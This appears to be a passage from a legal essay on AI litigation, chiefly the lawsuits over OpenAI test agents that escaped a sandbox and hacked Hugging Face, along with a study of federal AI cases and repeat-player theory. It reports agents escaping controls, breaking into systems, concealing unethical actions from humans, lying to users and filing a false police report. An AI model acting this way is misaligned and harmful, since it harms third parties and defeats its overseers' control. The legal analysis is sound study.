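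A rejected job applicant loses the most from the withdrawal. The Product Liability Directive does not cover discrimination or lost earnings without an injury, so she has to prove her case under national law, where access to the employer's software depends on each country's court rules.

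## AI agents that broke into other companies' computers

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its experimental models could hack. The tests used AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves with computers and other tools, and OpenAI had left off the filters that stop its public models from attacking anyone. Hundreds of agents escaped a closed test environment, got onto the internet, and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in an attack that lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it found out only days later, when Hugging Face told it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*.

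Nobody at OpenAI appears to have told the agents to break in. That makes hacking laws harder for complainants to use, because legislators wrote most of them for people who know they are breaking in. Even so, within four months a campaign group and at least nine states had cited incidents like this one in lawsuits against OpenAI, but Hugging Face had not sued.

### The victim that did not sue

On 28 July Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish complete records of what the agents had done and to commit $100 million worth of computing power so that researchers and developers could build better defences. He saw the attack as a problem for the whole industry, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). Some security researchers disagreed and blamed ordinary human error in setting up the tests.

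A court could not have given Delangue most of what he wanted. California's computer crime statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, lets the owner of a hacked computer sue for losses. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does the same if the losses, including the cost of investigating and repairing the damage, reach $5,000 in a year. If 30 Hugging Face engineers had worked on the breach for four weeks at $5,000 a week each, the company could have claimed $600,000 for their time. No judge would have added $100 million of computing power for other people's research. Hugging Face could have demanded the agents' records as evidence, but OpenAI would have asked the judge to keep them confidential, and Delangue wanted everyone to have them.

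Hugging Face would also have had to prove that OpenAI entered its computers knowingly, under the Californian statute, or intentionally, under the federal one. A negligence claim would not require such proof, but Californian courts usually refuse damages for negligence that causes only financial loss. In 2019 the state's highest court rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak drove residents out of the neighbourhood.

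Hugging Face may also have had commercial reasons not to sue. It hosts some of OpenAI's models, and a lawsuit would have let OpenAI's lawyers examine Hugging Face's security. Hugging Face can still sue, as it has two years to do so under the federal statute and three under the Californian one.

### Borrowing a crime statute

On 29 September, the New York non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said it sued because Hugging Face, the obvious complainant, was doing nothing, for what he called "structural reasons" (Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026)).

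LASST could not sue under the computer crime statute, because only the owner or lessee of the computers or data can. It instead used California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California courts let claimants under this law "borrow" almost any other statute, because a company that breaks a statute in the course of business has committed an unlawful practice. The claimant can sue even if the borrowed statute gives them no right to. In 1998 California's highest court let a company called Stop Youth Addiction sue a supermarket chain for selling cigarettes to children, although only prosecutors could enforce the criminal ban on those sales.

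Borrowing changes who can sue, but LASST must still prove everything the computer crime statute requires, including that OpenAI "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's computers or caused the agents to. OpenAI could also argue that legislators reserved civil claims for the owners of hacked computers, so nobody else should be able to sue through another law. That argument often fails, because California courts usually allow borrowing unless legislators have clearly ruled it out.

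Private claimants under the Unfair Competition Law can get a court order and recover money they lost to the company, but they can't get damages. LASST asks for an order barring OpenAI from knowingly entering other people's computers, directly or through its agents. Whitmer told Lotz he hoped an order would change how the whole industry develops its models (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

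LASST also argues that OpenAI's conduct was unfair because the company runs dangerous tests and leaves others to bear the consequences. As evidence, it cites a letter in which OpenAI and other technology companies urged organisations to prioritise cyber defence. This argument does not depend on the crime statute, because an unfair practice need not break any other law, but Californian courts have never agreed on a test for unfairness in cases like this.

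OpenAI called the breach a serious incident and said it had taken several steps in response, but described the lawsuit as "completely without merit".

### A campaign group's own injury

When Stop Youth Addiction sued, anyone could bring a claim under the Unfair Competition Law on the public's behalf. Some lawyers abused this by threatening small businesses over trivial breaches and collecting settlements. In 2004 California voters changed the law so that private claimants must have lost money or property themselves.

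LASST says it lost dozens of hours of staff time, which it took from other projects to brief regulators, campaigners and the public about the breach. California's highest court accepted this kind of loss in 2023, in a doctors' association's case against the insurer Aetna. The association had spent 200 to 250 hours of staff time opposing Aetna's rules that discouraged doctors from sending patients outside its network. The court held that staff time counts as a loss if the group already had a genuine mission, the practice threatened that mission, and the group did not spend the time on the lawsuit itself.

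LASST may have trouble meeting the last condition. The doctors' association spent the time advising its members and lobbying, whereas LASST is a legal organisation that sued less than three months after the attack. OpenAI can argue that briefing regulators about a breach is part of preparing a lawsuit over it. LASST would have to show that it would have given the briefings even without a lawsuit.

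LASST would almost certainly lose on this point in federal court. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held that anti-abortion doctors' groups could not challenge federal rules on the abortion drug mifepristone. The groups had spent money studying the drug and campaigning against the rules, but the Court said an organisation cannot "spend its way into standing". It distinguished a 1982 case in which a property owner had lied to a fair housing group's testers about which flats were free, because the lies interfered directly with the group's counselling service. OpenAI gave LASST a reason to take on new work but did not interfere with the work it was already doing.

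OpenAI will find it hard to use the federal standing rule. A company sued under state law in its home state usually cannot move the case to federal court just because the complainant comes from elsewhere. Even if OpenAI could move the case, a federal judge who found no standing would have to send it back, as happened in Thornley's case against Clearview.

Because LASST wants a court order to prevent future hacking, it also needs evidence that the agents could escape again. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST relies on incidents that came to light after July, including a May attack on RubyGems, a site that distributes software, and others on Australian government websites.

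On 12 November, four other non-profits, including Public Citizen, used the same law to ask a San Francisco judge to freeze the development of the most advanced models at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Whitmer is one of their lawyers. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents at several companies, including a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. It also quotes the companies' own warnings, such as a passage in Anthropic's stock market filing about a disaster too large for the entire insurance industry to cover.

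These groups call practices such as letting AI systems improve themselves unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). LASST can point to a statute against breaking into computers, but the four groups will have a harder time finding one against developing a model that might be dangerous later. Like LASST, they must also show that they suffered a loss themselves. None of the companies had filed a response by 13 November.

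### Blaming the machine

LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which has applied since January 2026. Under this section, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system alleged to have harmed someone may not argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Suppose a shop's AI agent orders stock from a supplier, then cancels a rival customer's delivery to get the shop's goods sooner. If the rival sues, the shop cannot defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own. The section still lets the shop argue that the delivery would have been late anyway, that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, or that the agent's developer was to blame.

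OpenAI therefore cannot defend itself by saying that its agents went rogue. It can still argue that it did not know what they were doing, because the computer crime statute requires the complainant to prove knowledge, and section 1714.46 does not remove that burden. The section is more useful to a complainant in a negligence case, where a company might otherwise argue that the agent's own decision broke the link between the company's carelessness and the harm.

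Another difficulty is that the section applies to AI that has allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", but the agents attacked Hugging Face. LASST would have to persuade the court that the hours its staff spent are a harm the agents caused.

### California's nuisance claim

The states moved more slowly than LASST but had better ways to get evidence. In early August, 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to keep all its records of the breach, including notes an agent wrote to itself about escaping its controls (Stan's *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (2026)). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation that month and sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legal demand for documents, on 29 September (California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). He was dissatisfied with OpenAI's answers,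 which he described as mostly blog posts, public information and redacted letters.

Bonta sued on 16 November. SB 53, the state's law on powerful models, did not cover the breach, so he relied on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance. He alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. In some of those incidents, the agents reached other organisations' employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses.

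Traditional examples of a public nuisance are a blocked road, which interferes with everyone's right to use it, and a factory that pollutes the air. Officials can ask a court to order whoever is responsible to end the nuisance and clean it up.

Since the 1990s, states have tried to apply nuisance law to products. In 1994 Mississippi sued the tobacco companies, partly for nuisance, to recover what it had spent on treating sick smokers. Smokers who sued had usually lost because juries thought they had chosen to smoke, but the state had made no such choice. In 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 other states about $206 billion over 25 years, before the courts had settled whether selling cigarettes was a nuisance.

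Courts faced the question again in lawsuits over opioid painkillers. In 2019 an Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million because its marketing had contributed to addiction in the state. Oklahoma's highest court overturned the award in 2021. It held that nuisance law does not cover making and selling a lawful product, partly because the company had no control over the pills once it had sold them. But the next year a federal judge in San Francisco held the pharmacy chain Walgreens liable under nuisance law for filling suspicious prescriptions. Drug companies and pharmacies have agreed to pay more than $50 billion nationally, mostly without a final ruling on whether nuisance law applied.

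The claim over OpenAI's agents is in some ways closer to the air pollution claims than to the opioid claims. OpenAI had not sold these models to anyone. It was running them on its own systems, and the danger spread beyond them. It also has the control that Johnson & Johnson lacked, since it can change how it tests or stop testing.

The public nuisance claim is weakest on whether the agents interfered with a public right. Hugging Face and the other hacked organisations each have their own computers and could sue over their own losses, so a judge may see 80 private wrongs rather than a public one. Bonta answers that a future loss of control could affect anyone who depends on a computer or an internet connection. Courts do sometimes treat a risk as a nuisance, as with explosives stored beside a town. But explosives endanger everyone nearby at once, whereas the agents attacked particular targets.

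If the state wins, the judge could order OpenAI to isolate and monitor its tests, and perhaps to pay for protecting the public. In a California lead paint case, a judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund to make homes safe. After an appeals court narrowed the order to homes built before 1951, the companies settled for $305 million.

Bonta's other claim is that OpenAI deceived the public. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company assured people its experiments ran under strict control and constant oversight. An official who sues for deception under the Unfair Competition Law has to show only that such statements were likely to mislead people.

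The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what counts as a violation. If a judge counted 80 escapes, the limit would be $200,000. Counting each of the roughly 700 agents that LASST says joined the attack would give $1.75 million. If each misleading statement counted, and a million Californians had each received one, the limit would be $2.5 billion. A California appeal court accepted the last method in 2022, when it upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each misleading communication.

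OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer faces, and pointed to the technical report it had published on the attack. The first argument might make a judge wary of an order against one company, but it does not contradict Bonta's claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own tests.

### Florida and the eight states

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June, six weeks before the attack. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) concerns ChatGPT's effects on Floridians, including suicides and mass shootings, and names the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports ten claims, including deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. The state expressly gave up any federal claim, presumably to keep the case in its own courts.

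On 28 September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. Of the state officials who have sued, he has asked for the broadest order and the one least connected to the original claim. Before granting a temporary injunction, a judge normally asks whether the complainant is likely to win and whether waiting would cause harm that money cannot repair. Evidence that ChatGPT misled parents in Florida is barely relevant to whether OpenAI may train a new model in California. The nuisance claim in the June complaint is also about a product that people use, so it is more vulnerable than Bonta's to the objection that defeated Oklahoma.

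Florida has an easier standard for penalties. Its consumer protection statute allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, according to OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*. When the state sued, OpenAI replied that it was adding protections for children, such as a tool that estimates a user's age (ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*). OpenAI's reply addressed the June complaint but not the request to halt development.

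The eight states that sued in October, mainly over ChatGPT's effects on children and vulnerable adults, treated the agents as further evidence that OpenAI had misled people about its testing. Fortune reports that they also accuse it of creating agents that lied to users and wrote themselves new instructions. The claim about testing does not depend on whether OpenAI hacked anyone. If OpenAI promised careful testing and its agents escaped because the testing was careless, the promise was misleading, even if the company they attacked was in another state.

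OpenAI said it was reviewing what it called misaligned models and had found nothing close to the July attack. It told California about more than 80 losses of control, which does not necessarily contradict that statement, because most of them may have been much less serious. But a state trying to prove that a statement about testing was misleading can use minor escapes as well as major ones.

### Federal, criminal and foreign complainants

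Republican Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri wrote to Altman on 9 September to open an inquiry, and called OpenAI's decisions "reckless" (Kapko 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). A senator can demand documents and embarrass a company but cannot impose a remedy. The FTC confirmed in September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. The agency could use the same deception theory as the states.

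No prosecutor appears to have brought charges over the attack. Florida opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April, but it concerns the shooting at Florida State University. A federal prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that somebody intentionally entered Hugging Face's computers.

The agents also took data from Australian government websites and attacked a German site, DseWiki. European law is a little more helpful to a prosecutor. Under a 2013 EU directive, member states must be able to hold a company liable if poor supervision let someone under its authority hack for its benefit. Australia's Criminal Code goes further and lets a court find that a company had the necessary knowledge or intention because its culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. Bonta's complaint describes such a culture, which he says put growth ahead of safety. But both rules assume that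 a person did the hacking, which may not be true here.

A European data protection authority might have fewer problems if the agents collected Europeans' personal data. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a company can be fined for a careless violation of the GDPR even if its managers didn't know about it. The authority would still have to show that OpenAI was responsible for using data it had never decided to collect.

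| Complainant | Law | What the complainant has to prove | Remedy sought | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | State and federal computer crime statutes | Its own losses, and that OpenAI entered its computers knowingly or intentionally | Damages, if it sued | No lawsuit, asked for disclosure and computing power |
| LASST | Unfair Competition Law, borrowing the state crime statute | Its own loss, and knowing entry, or else an unfair practice | Order against hacking | Filed 29 September |
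| Public Citizen and three other groups | Unfair Competition Law | Their own loss, and that developing the models is unlawful or unfair | Freeze on development | Filed 12 November |
| California | Public nuisance | Harm or danger to the public, and knowledge of the hazard | Order to end the danger | Filed 16 November |
| California | Unfair Competition Law | Statements likely to mislead, no knowledge needed | Order, profits, penalties | Filed 16 November |
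| Florida | Consumer law, tort, public nuisance | For penalties, that OpenAI knew or should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive | Penalties, halt to development without oversight | Filed 1 June, injunction requested 28 September |
| Eight other states | State consumer protection laws | Misleading statements about testing, with no need to prove knowing entry | Penalties, changes to products | Filed 14 October |
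| Federal prosecutors | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Intentional entry, beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal penalties | No charges known |

### Can a company knowingly do what nobody noticed?

LASST alleges that OpenAI knowingly broke into Hugging Face, while Bonta alleges that it knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Bonta's allegation is much easier to prove, because OpenAI has published accounts of what its models can do and it deliberately left the filters off for these tests.

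A court would have to decide whose knowledge counts. Courts normally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. If an employee had broken into Hugging Face to improve a test result, a court would probably treat the company as having knowingly broken in, even if the employee's manager had no idea. The agents seem to have acted much like that employee. A report by METR, a research non-profit, found that some of them reasoned that their actions were "out of scope and unethical" and did not try to tell any human.

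But the rule about employees depends on the law of agency, which concerns people. California's Civil Code provides that "any person" may be an agent, and the leading American summary of agency law states that a computer program cannot be one. Section 1714.46 does not change this. A court could extend the rule to AI agents on the ground that OpenAI chose to use them and stood to benefit from their work. It would then have to decide what it means for a model to know something, and a judge who can rule on narrower grounds has good reason to avoid that question.

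The alternative is to look at OpenAI's staff, who LASST argues either knew or were wilfully blind. In a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court defined wilful blindness as believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it, so carelessness is not enough. Californian judges do not have to use that definition, but California's criminal law has a similar idea.

The dates help LASST. It alleges that the agents first reached the internet by 26 May. On 5 July OpenAI took offline an internal tool that the agents had taken over, and on 7 July it resumed the tests, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. If staff understood in early July that agents had been getting out, and restarted the tests without checking where they had gone, a judge might call that wilful blindness. If they thought they had found and fixed a fault, they were at most careless. Bonta's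 complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs, and only the first would help LASST. Staff messages that OpenAI has not published probably show which it was.

In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and crashed thousands of them. He said he had never meant to do any damage. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction because he had meant the program to enter computers he had no right to use, and prosecutors did not have to prove that he intended the damage. OpenAI, by contrast, can say that it never meant its agents to leave the test environment.

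That answer gets weaker with each incident. Suppose a company runs 10,000 tests a year and agents escape in 80 of them. The company can be nearly certain that agents will escape next year, though the chance in any one test is less than 1%. Courts generally do not treat this as knowing that a particular event will happen. A builder who puts up a hundred tower blocks can predict that some workers will die, but does not knowingly kill them. However, the prediction makes it very hard for the builder to claim that a death was unforeseeable, and negligence requires foreseeability.

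Nuisance law in California seems to require knowledge of the hazard, but not of the particular victims. In the lead paint case, the appeal court required proof that the companies knew of the hazard when they promoted the paint for use inside homes, but not that they knew which children it would poison. On that test, Bonta would have to show that OpenAI knew its agents could escape and attack others, but not that anyone there knew they were attacking Hugging Face. Knowledge also affects the penalties he can obtain for deception, because the judge must consider whether the misconduct was wilful when setting them.

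LASST would face the same difficulty even if it won. The order it wants would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" entering other people's computers, so if OpenAI's agents escaped unnoticed again, the company could argue that it had not broken the order. An order to watch the tests in real time and stop them when an agent gets out would be easier to enforce, because OpenAI would breach it by failing to watch.

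## How far the complainant explains the outcome

Over one break-in at Hugging Face, a campaign group has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, while California's deception claim requires only misleading statements. It is tempting to conclude that whoever complains decides which law applies. But the group and the state also differ in their budgets and their access to evidence, and OpenAI makes choices of its own. The argument for the complainant's influence is easier to test in steps:

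1. Different complainants can use different causes of action.
2. The cause of action fixes what the complainant must prove and what they can win.
3. Courts and regulators decide only the questions that somebody brings to them.
4. Their decisions, and the settlements that often replace decisions, guide what companies and later complainants do.
5. The complainant therefore shapes the law that governs AI harms.

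The conclusion requires only the two statements about causes of action if it means that complainants select the law for their own cases, but it requires everything on the list if it means that they fix the law for later complainants.

### Pleading everything at once

Complainants can rely on several laws at once. In December 2024 two Texas parents sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google over the harm they say Character.AI did to a 17-year-old boy and an 11-year-old child. The boy's mother attached the complaint to her evidence to a US Senate subcommittee, *Testimony of A.F.* (A.F., 2025). The parents rely on product liability, negligence, unjust enrichment, intentional infliction of emotional distress, the Texas consumer statute and a federal act on children's online privacy. They also argue that Character.AI was negligent because its chatbots gave therapy without a licence.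 Pennsylvania later sued the company over similar conduct. The parents also asked for the app to be taken offline until the company had made it safe, a remedy similar to a regulator's order.

The choice of complainant helps explain the outcome because complainants cannot all use every law. Adding a law to a complaint does not make it easier to win under that law. Only the FTC and state attorneys general can enforce the children's privacy act, and it covers only children under 13, so the boy would fall outside it. The boy's family, unlike Pennsylvania, would have to prove that the supposed therapy harmed someone. Judges dismiss the claims that do not fit, and the remaining claims determine what evidence the parties exchange and what remedies the family can get.

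Different laws can also lead to the same change. Italy's data protection authority, Megan Garcia and the eight states that sued in October 2026 all objected that a chatbot company did too little to identify children, and a reliable age check would address much of all three complaints. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued, before any judge had decided which of their claims could go ahead. In cases like these, the choice of law affects who gets the money more than what the company does. It has more effect on what companies do when complainants object to different things, such as Eightfold's secrecy and the gap between groups that Mobley alleges against Workday.

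### Who sues whom in federal court

Yu and Hutson's review of US federal court opinions is the broadest evidence on which complainants use which laws. They searched GovInfo, the government's public archive, for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", and kept opinions in which the keyword appeared in the first ten pages. Their final search, on 25 April 2026, produced 727 opinions. One member of the team read them and removed 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute, leaving 559.

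The team based its categories on a list of policy problems by the law professor Ryan Calo, and revised them over five rounds of reading ten random opinions. OpenAI's GPT-5 then coded the rest. To check the coding, the team used kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when coders agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. On 50 random opinions, kappa was 0.86 for topics and 0.94 for AI systems and litigants. On 70 opinions, it was 0.84 for whether each party owned the AI, used it or was subject to it. These scores are high, but 50 random opinions would include only about two on discrimination, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the rarest topics were coded.

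| Topic | Opinions | Share of all 559 | Share of the 342 about disputes over AI itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in legal proceedings | 217 | 38.8% | Left out |
| Intellectual property | 135 | 24.2% | 39.5% |
| Consumer protection | 86 | 15.4% | 25.1% |
| Data protection | 43 | 7.7% | 12.6% |
| Harmful conduct, mostly tort | 38 | 6.8% | 11.1% |
| Discrimination and bias | 22 | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Competition | 18 | 3.2% | 5.3% |

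In the largest group, 217 opinions, AI was only a tool in the litigation, typically because someone had filed a document that a chatbot had written. Yu and Hutson leave these opinions out when they count litigants, so those figures cover the other 342. Their summary table of topics uses a total of 469, apparently because it includes only 127 of the 217. Discrimination accounts for 4.7% of that total and consumer protection for 18.3%.

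| Party | Times suing | Times sued | What they sued over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 150 | 43 | Consumer protection 45%, data protection 28%, intellectual property 27%, harmful conduct 23% |
| Companies | 138 | 265 | Intellectual property 59%, consumer protection 30% |
| Investors | 23 | 2 | Mostly securities fraud or misleading claims about AI |
| Government bodies | 21 | 24 | Consumer protection in 9, with the Securities and Exchange Commission prominent |
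| Others | 10 | 8 | Various |

The percentages for individuals add up to 123% because many relied on more than one kind of law, as the Texas parents did. In 37 of the opinions, the individuals sued as a class, and 25 of those classes used consumer protection law. That category is broad, however, because Yu and Hutson include securities fraud in it.

In 57 of the study's 135 intellectual property opinions, one owner of an AI system was suing another. In its 22 discrimination opinions, people subject to a system sued the organisation that used it 14 times and the system's owner seven times, so Mobley made the less common choice by suing the software company.

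Companies and individuals sue about equally often but under different laws, as the argument predicts. However, companies sue over patents largely because they own patents, and the study cannot separate the effect of who complained from the effect of what had happened to them. The complaints about Clearview's database are better evidence, because groups, states and regulators all complained about the same photographs.

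Yu and Hutson also compared their opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI failures and harms, as it stood on 16 March 2026. Discrimination and unequal performance made up 147 of roughly 988 incidents, or 14.9%, about three times the 4.7% share among opinions in the summary table. The ratio falls to a little over two to one without the opinions about filings and other litigation tools, which seems a fairer comparison because those opinions do not concern harm of this kind. Safety failures and limitations of AI systems made up 26.4% of incidents but had no clear counterpart in the opinions. Intellectual property was the most common dispute over AI itself in the opinions, but its nearest equivalent in the database accounted for two incidents.

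The comparison is rough, because one person matched the two sets of categories and a single lawsuit can produce several opinions. Yu and Hutson partly attribute the shortage of discrimination cases to the need to prove intent. Constitutional claims do require that proof, but the main statutes on jobs and housing also allow disparate impact claims, which do not. In those areas, getting data on other applicants may be the greater obstacle.

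The study excludes state courts, so it misses the ACLU's case against Clearview, the 33 coordinated cases against OpenAI in San Francisco and the main lawsuits over OpenAI's escaped agents. It also misses confidential settlements and private arbitrations, though the EEOC's case against iTutorGroup did produce an opinion. The search would also have missed opinions that referred only to an "algorithm". The tort figures in particular probably understate how often people sue over injuries linked to AI.

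### Which questions a judge may answer

American judges usually decide only the issues that the parties raise. In *Clark v. Sweeney* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed an appeal court that had replaced a prisoner's simple complaint about his lawyer with a different claim, and told it to consider the original. In May 2026 it reversed the same appeal court for a similar mistake, according to Mealey's *Supreme Court Reverses Ruling In Immigration Judges' Speech Policy Dispute* (2026). A judge hearing the claim that Eightfold compiled secret reports on applicants therefore cannot decide that its scores discriminate against women unless someone has alleged it.

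Complainants do not fully control which law governs their case. US federal judges should not dismiss a complaint merely because it names the wrong legal theory, provided that the facts support a claim. In much of continental Europe, the parties present the facts and the remedy they seek, and the judge can apply a legal rule that neither side cited. Complainants there have less control over how their case is legally classified, though their choice of facts and remedy still limits what the judge can do. Regulators can also act without a complaint, as the Italian data protection authority did when it inspected Foodinho. The regulator then takes the complainant's role, so a case can be decided even if no victim complains.

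An enforcer can also apply law from outside its own field. In February 2019 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, prohibited Facebook from combining people's data from its own service, other services such as Instagram, and outside websites unless they consented. Until then, Facebook's terms had required people to accept this or stop using the service. The authority accused Facebook of abusing a dominant position under competition law, but it relied on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to show that those terms were abusive.

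Meta challenged this. In *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a competition authority may find a breach of the GDPR if it needs that finding to establish an abuse. The authority must cooperate with the data protection authorities and cannot depart from a decision they have already made about the same or similar terms. If they are examining those terms, it must consult them, but it can continue its own investigation if they don't object or don't reply within a reasonable time. The Court added that people can validly consent to a dominant company's use of their data, but the company must prove that they consented freely, and its dominance is an important factor in judging whether they did.

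Meta withdrew its remaining appeal, and the authority closed the case in October 2024. Users can now keep their Facebook and Instagram accounts separate and refuse to have data from outside websites added, according to the Bundeskartellamt's *Facebook proceeding concluded* (2024). A data protection authority might have wanted much the same changes. *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, an academic commentary on the ruling, suggests that the European Commission could use the same reasoning in its own competition cases.

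A complainant can borrow standards from outside its usual body of law, but it must still meet the conditions of its own law. The Bundeskartellamt, for example, had to show that Facebook was dominant, which would have been very difficult with a small company such as Replika's maker. LASST is in a similar position with the hacking statute it has borrowed.

### The company's choices

A company can influence the case before anyone complains, because its terms of use often name the state whose law will apply and send disputes to arbitration. In the Texas case, Google and Character.AI's founders asked the court in March 2025 to send the families to arbitration under terms that the two sides had never signed with each other (MLex, *Lawsuit against Character.AI in Texas should be sent to arbitration, Google argues*, 2025). The parents replied that the clause could not bind children (MLex, *Character.AI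 arbitration clause not enforceable against children, parents argue*, 2025). A.F. testified that her son had supposedly accepted the terms at 15, that they capped the company's liability at $100, and that the company refused to take part after the family started arbitration.

Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025) reports that an arbitrator found one child's claims fell outside the arbitration clause, and a judge let them resume in October 2025. Families in Texas settled three months later, at the same time as Garcia. The Texas parents' claims remained tort claims throughout, but the arbitration dispute took up seven months in which a judge might have ruled on them.

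Companies can also move many cases from state to federal court if the complaint relies on federal law. In 2025 the Supreme Court made it easier for complainants to get these cases sent back. A pet owner had sued Royal Canin over dog food sold only on prescription, and the company moved her case to federal court. She then deleted her federal claims, and the Court ruled unanimously that the remaining state claims had to return to state court (SCOTUSblog, *Royal Canin U.S.A., Inc. v. Wullschleger*, 2025).

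The applicants suing Eightfold, whose case is now in federal court, could also try to return to state court by dropping their claim under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, although federal courts can hear some large class actions under state law alone. But that is their most useful claim, because the Act offers each of them a fixed sum. In such a case, the company's choice of court affects which law applies.

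In Europe, a company's address has a similar effect. The GDPR still applies to OpenAI in Italy, but because the company now has a base in Dublin, the Irish authority would probably be the first to interpret the regulation in a new case. The Bundeskartellamt ruling extends the lead authority's influence beyond data protection. If the Irish authority had already approved Facebook's terms, the German competition authority could not have found that they breached the GDPR.

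Lawyers influence the choice of law too. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed the Texas complaint, and the latter also represents Winters, the former pastor in Florida. Lawyers who work for a share of the damages have good reason to prefer laws with large or predictable awards, as do investors who pay for lawsuits in return for part of the proceeds. A lawyer may therefore have made a choice of law that appears to be the injured person's.

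### Repeat players

These lawyers have an advantage that Galanter (1974), in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, attributed to anyone who goes to court often. He distinguished "one-shotters", such as a person injured in a car crash, from "repeat players", such as an insurance company or a prosecutor. Repeat players know the procedure, draft the contracts and can risk losing a single case. They can also influence the rules by settling cases likely to produce a bad precedent and fighting those they expect to win. A one-shotter has no future case to think about and will usually accept money instead of pursuing a precedent. Galanter expected this to tilt precedents towards repeat players over time.

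In one of Galanter's examples, a car manufacturer might sensibly spend $40,000 worth of lawyers' time fighting a dealer's case that it could settle for $10,000, because the ruling would guide its dealings with every other dealer. Galanter presented all this as speculation, and noted that legal tradition and judges' own preferences also shape the rules.

OpenAI fits his description of a repeat player, and the Raines are one-shotters. If he is right, OpenAI will try to settle the cases with the most damaging transcripts, and the first appeal ruling on whether a chatbot is a product will come from a case with better facts for the company. Having 33 cases before one judge may weaken this advantage, since the judge can influence which go to trial first.

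Campaign groups and officials can also litigate for favourable rules rather than immediate gains. The ACLU sought restrictions on Clearview, not money for the people in its database, and a state attorney general can consider future cases, which a bereaved family rarely does. Lawyers for individuals have less freedom to do this. Galanter pointed out that ethical rules forbid them to sacrifice one client's case for the benefit of later clients, whereas a company's lawyer may drop a case to avoid a bad precedent. Critics say that the small group of lawyers who repeatedly lead mass lawsuits collude with the defence at their clients' expense. *It's Good to Have the 'Haves' on Your Side* uses Galanter's theory to defend these lawyers.

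Later research moderately supports his theory. *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts* summarises American studies in which governments generally won more often than businesses, and businesses more often than individuals. *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead over Time*, a study of federal appeals between 1925 and 1988, cites support from many courts but describes the advantage in 16 state supreme courts as modest. In an abstract published by Public Citizen, the law professors Andrea Chandrasekher and David Horton report that companies with more than one arbitration win more often than those with only one, even allowing for other differences.

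A Russian study, *Whither repeat players* (2023), found the opposite. In 9.8 million commercial disputes from 2012 to 2019, companies that went to court more often generally did worse. The study attributes this to companies with unfair practices being sued repeatedly. An AI company facing dozens of lawsuits may therefore be unusually careless as well as experienced in court. *A Classic at 25*, a later reflection on Galanter's essay, argues that success in court has relatively little to do with why powerful people do well in social life. Companies can also obtain rules without going to court, for example by lobbying, as the technology industry did over SB 53.

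These studies mostly count wins, and a settled case leaves no ruling to count. They are therefore weaker evidence for the claim that matters most here, that repeat players shape the law by choosing which cases reach a ruling.

### Selecting the law and fixing it

Most of the evidence supports the claim that complainants choose the law for their own cases. Legislators decide which laws are available, the facts rule some of them out, and a company can make others harder to use, but complainants often still have a choice, and it changes what they have to prove. Their choice determines the law for others much less often, because a later complainant can usually bring a case under a different law. The ACLU's settlement with Clearview did not prevent Vermont from continuing its suit under consumer law or the Dutch authority from using the GDPR.

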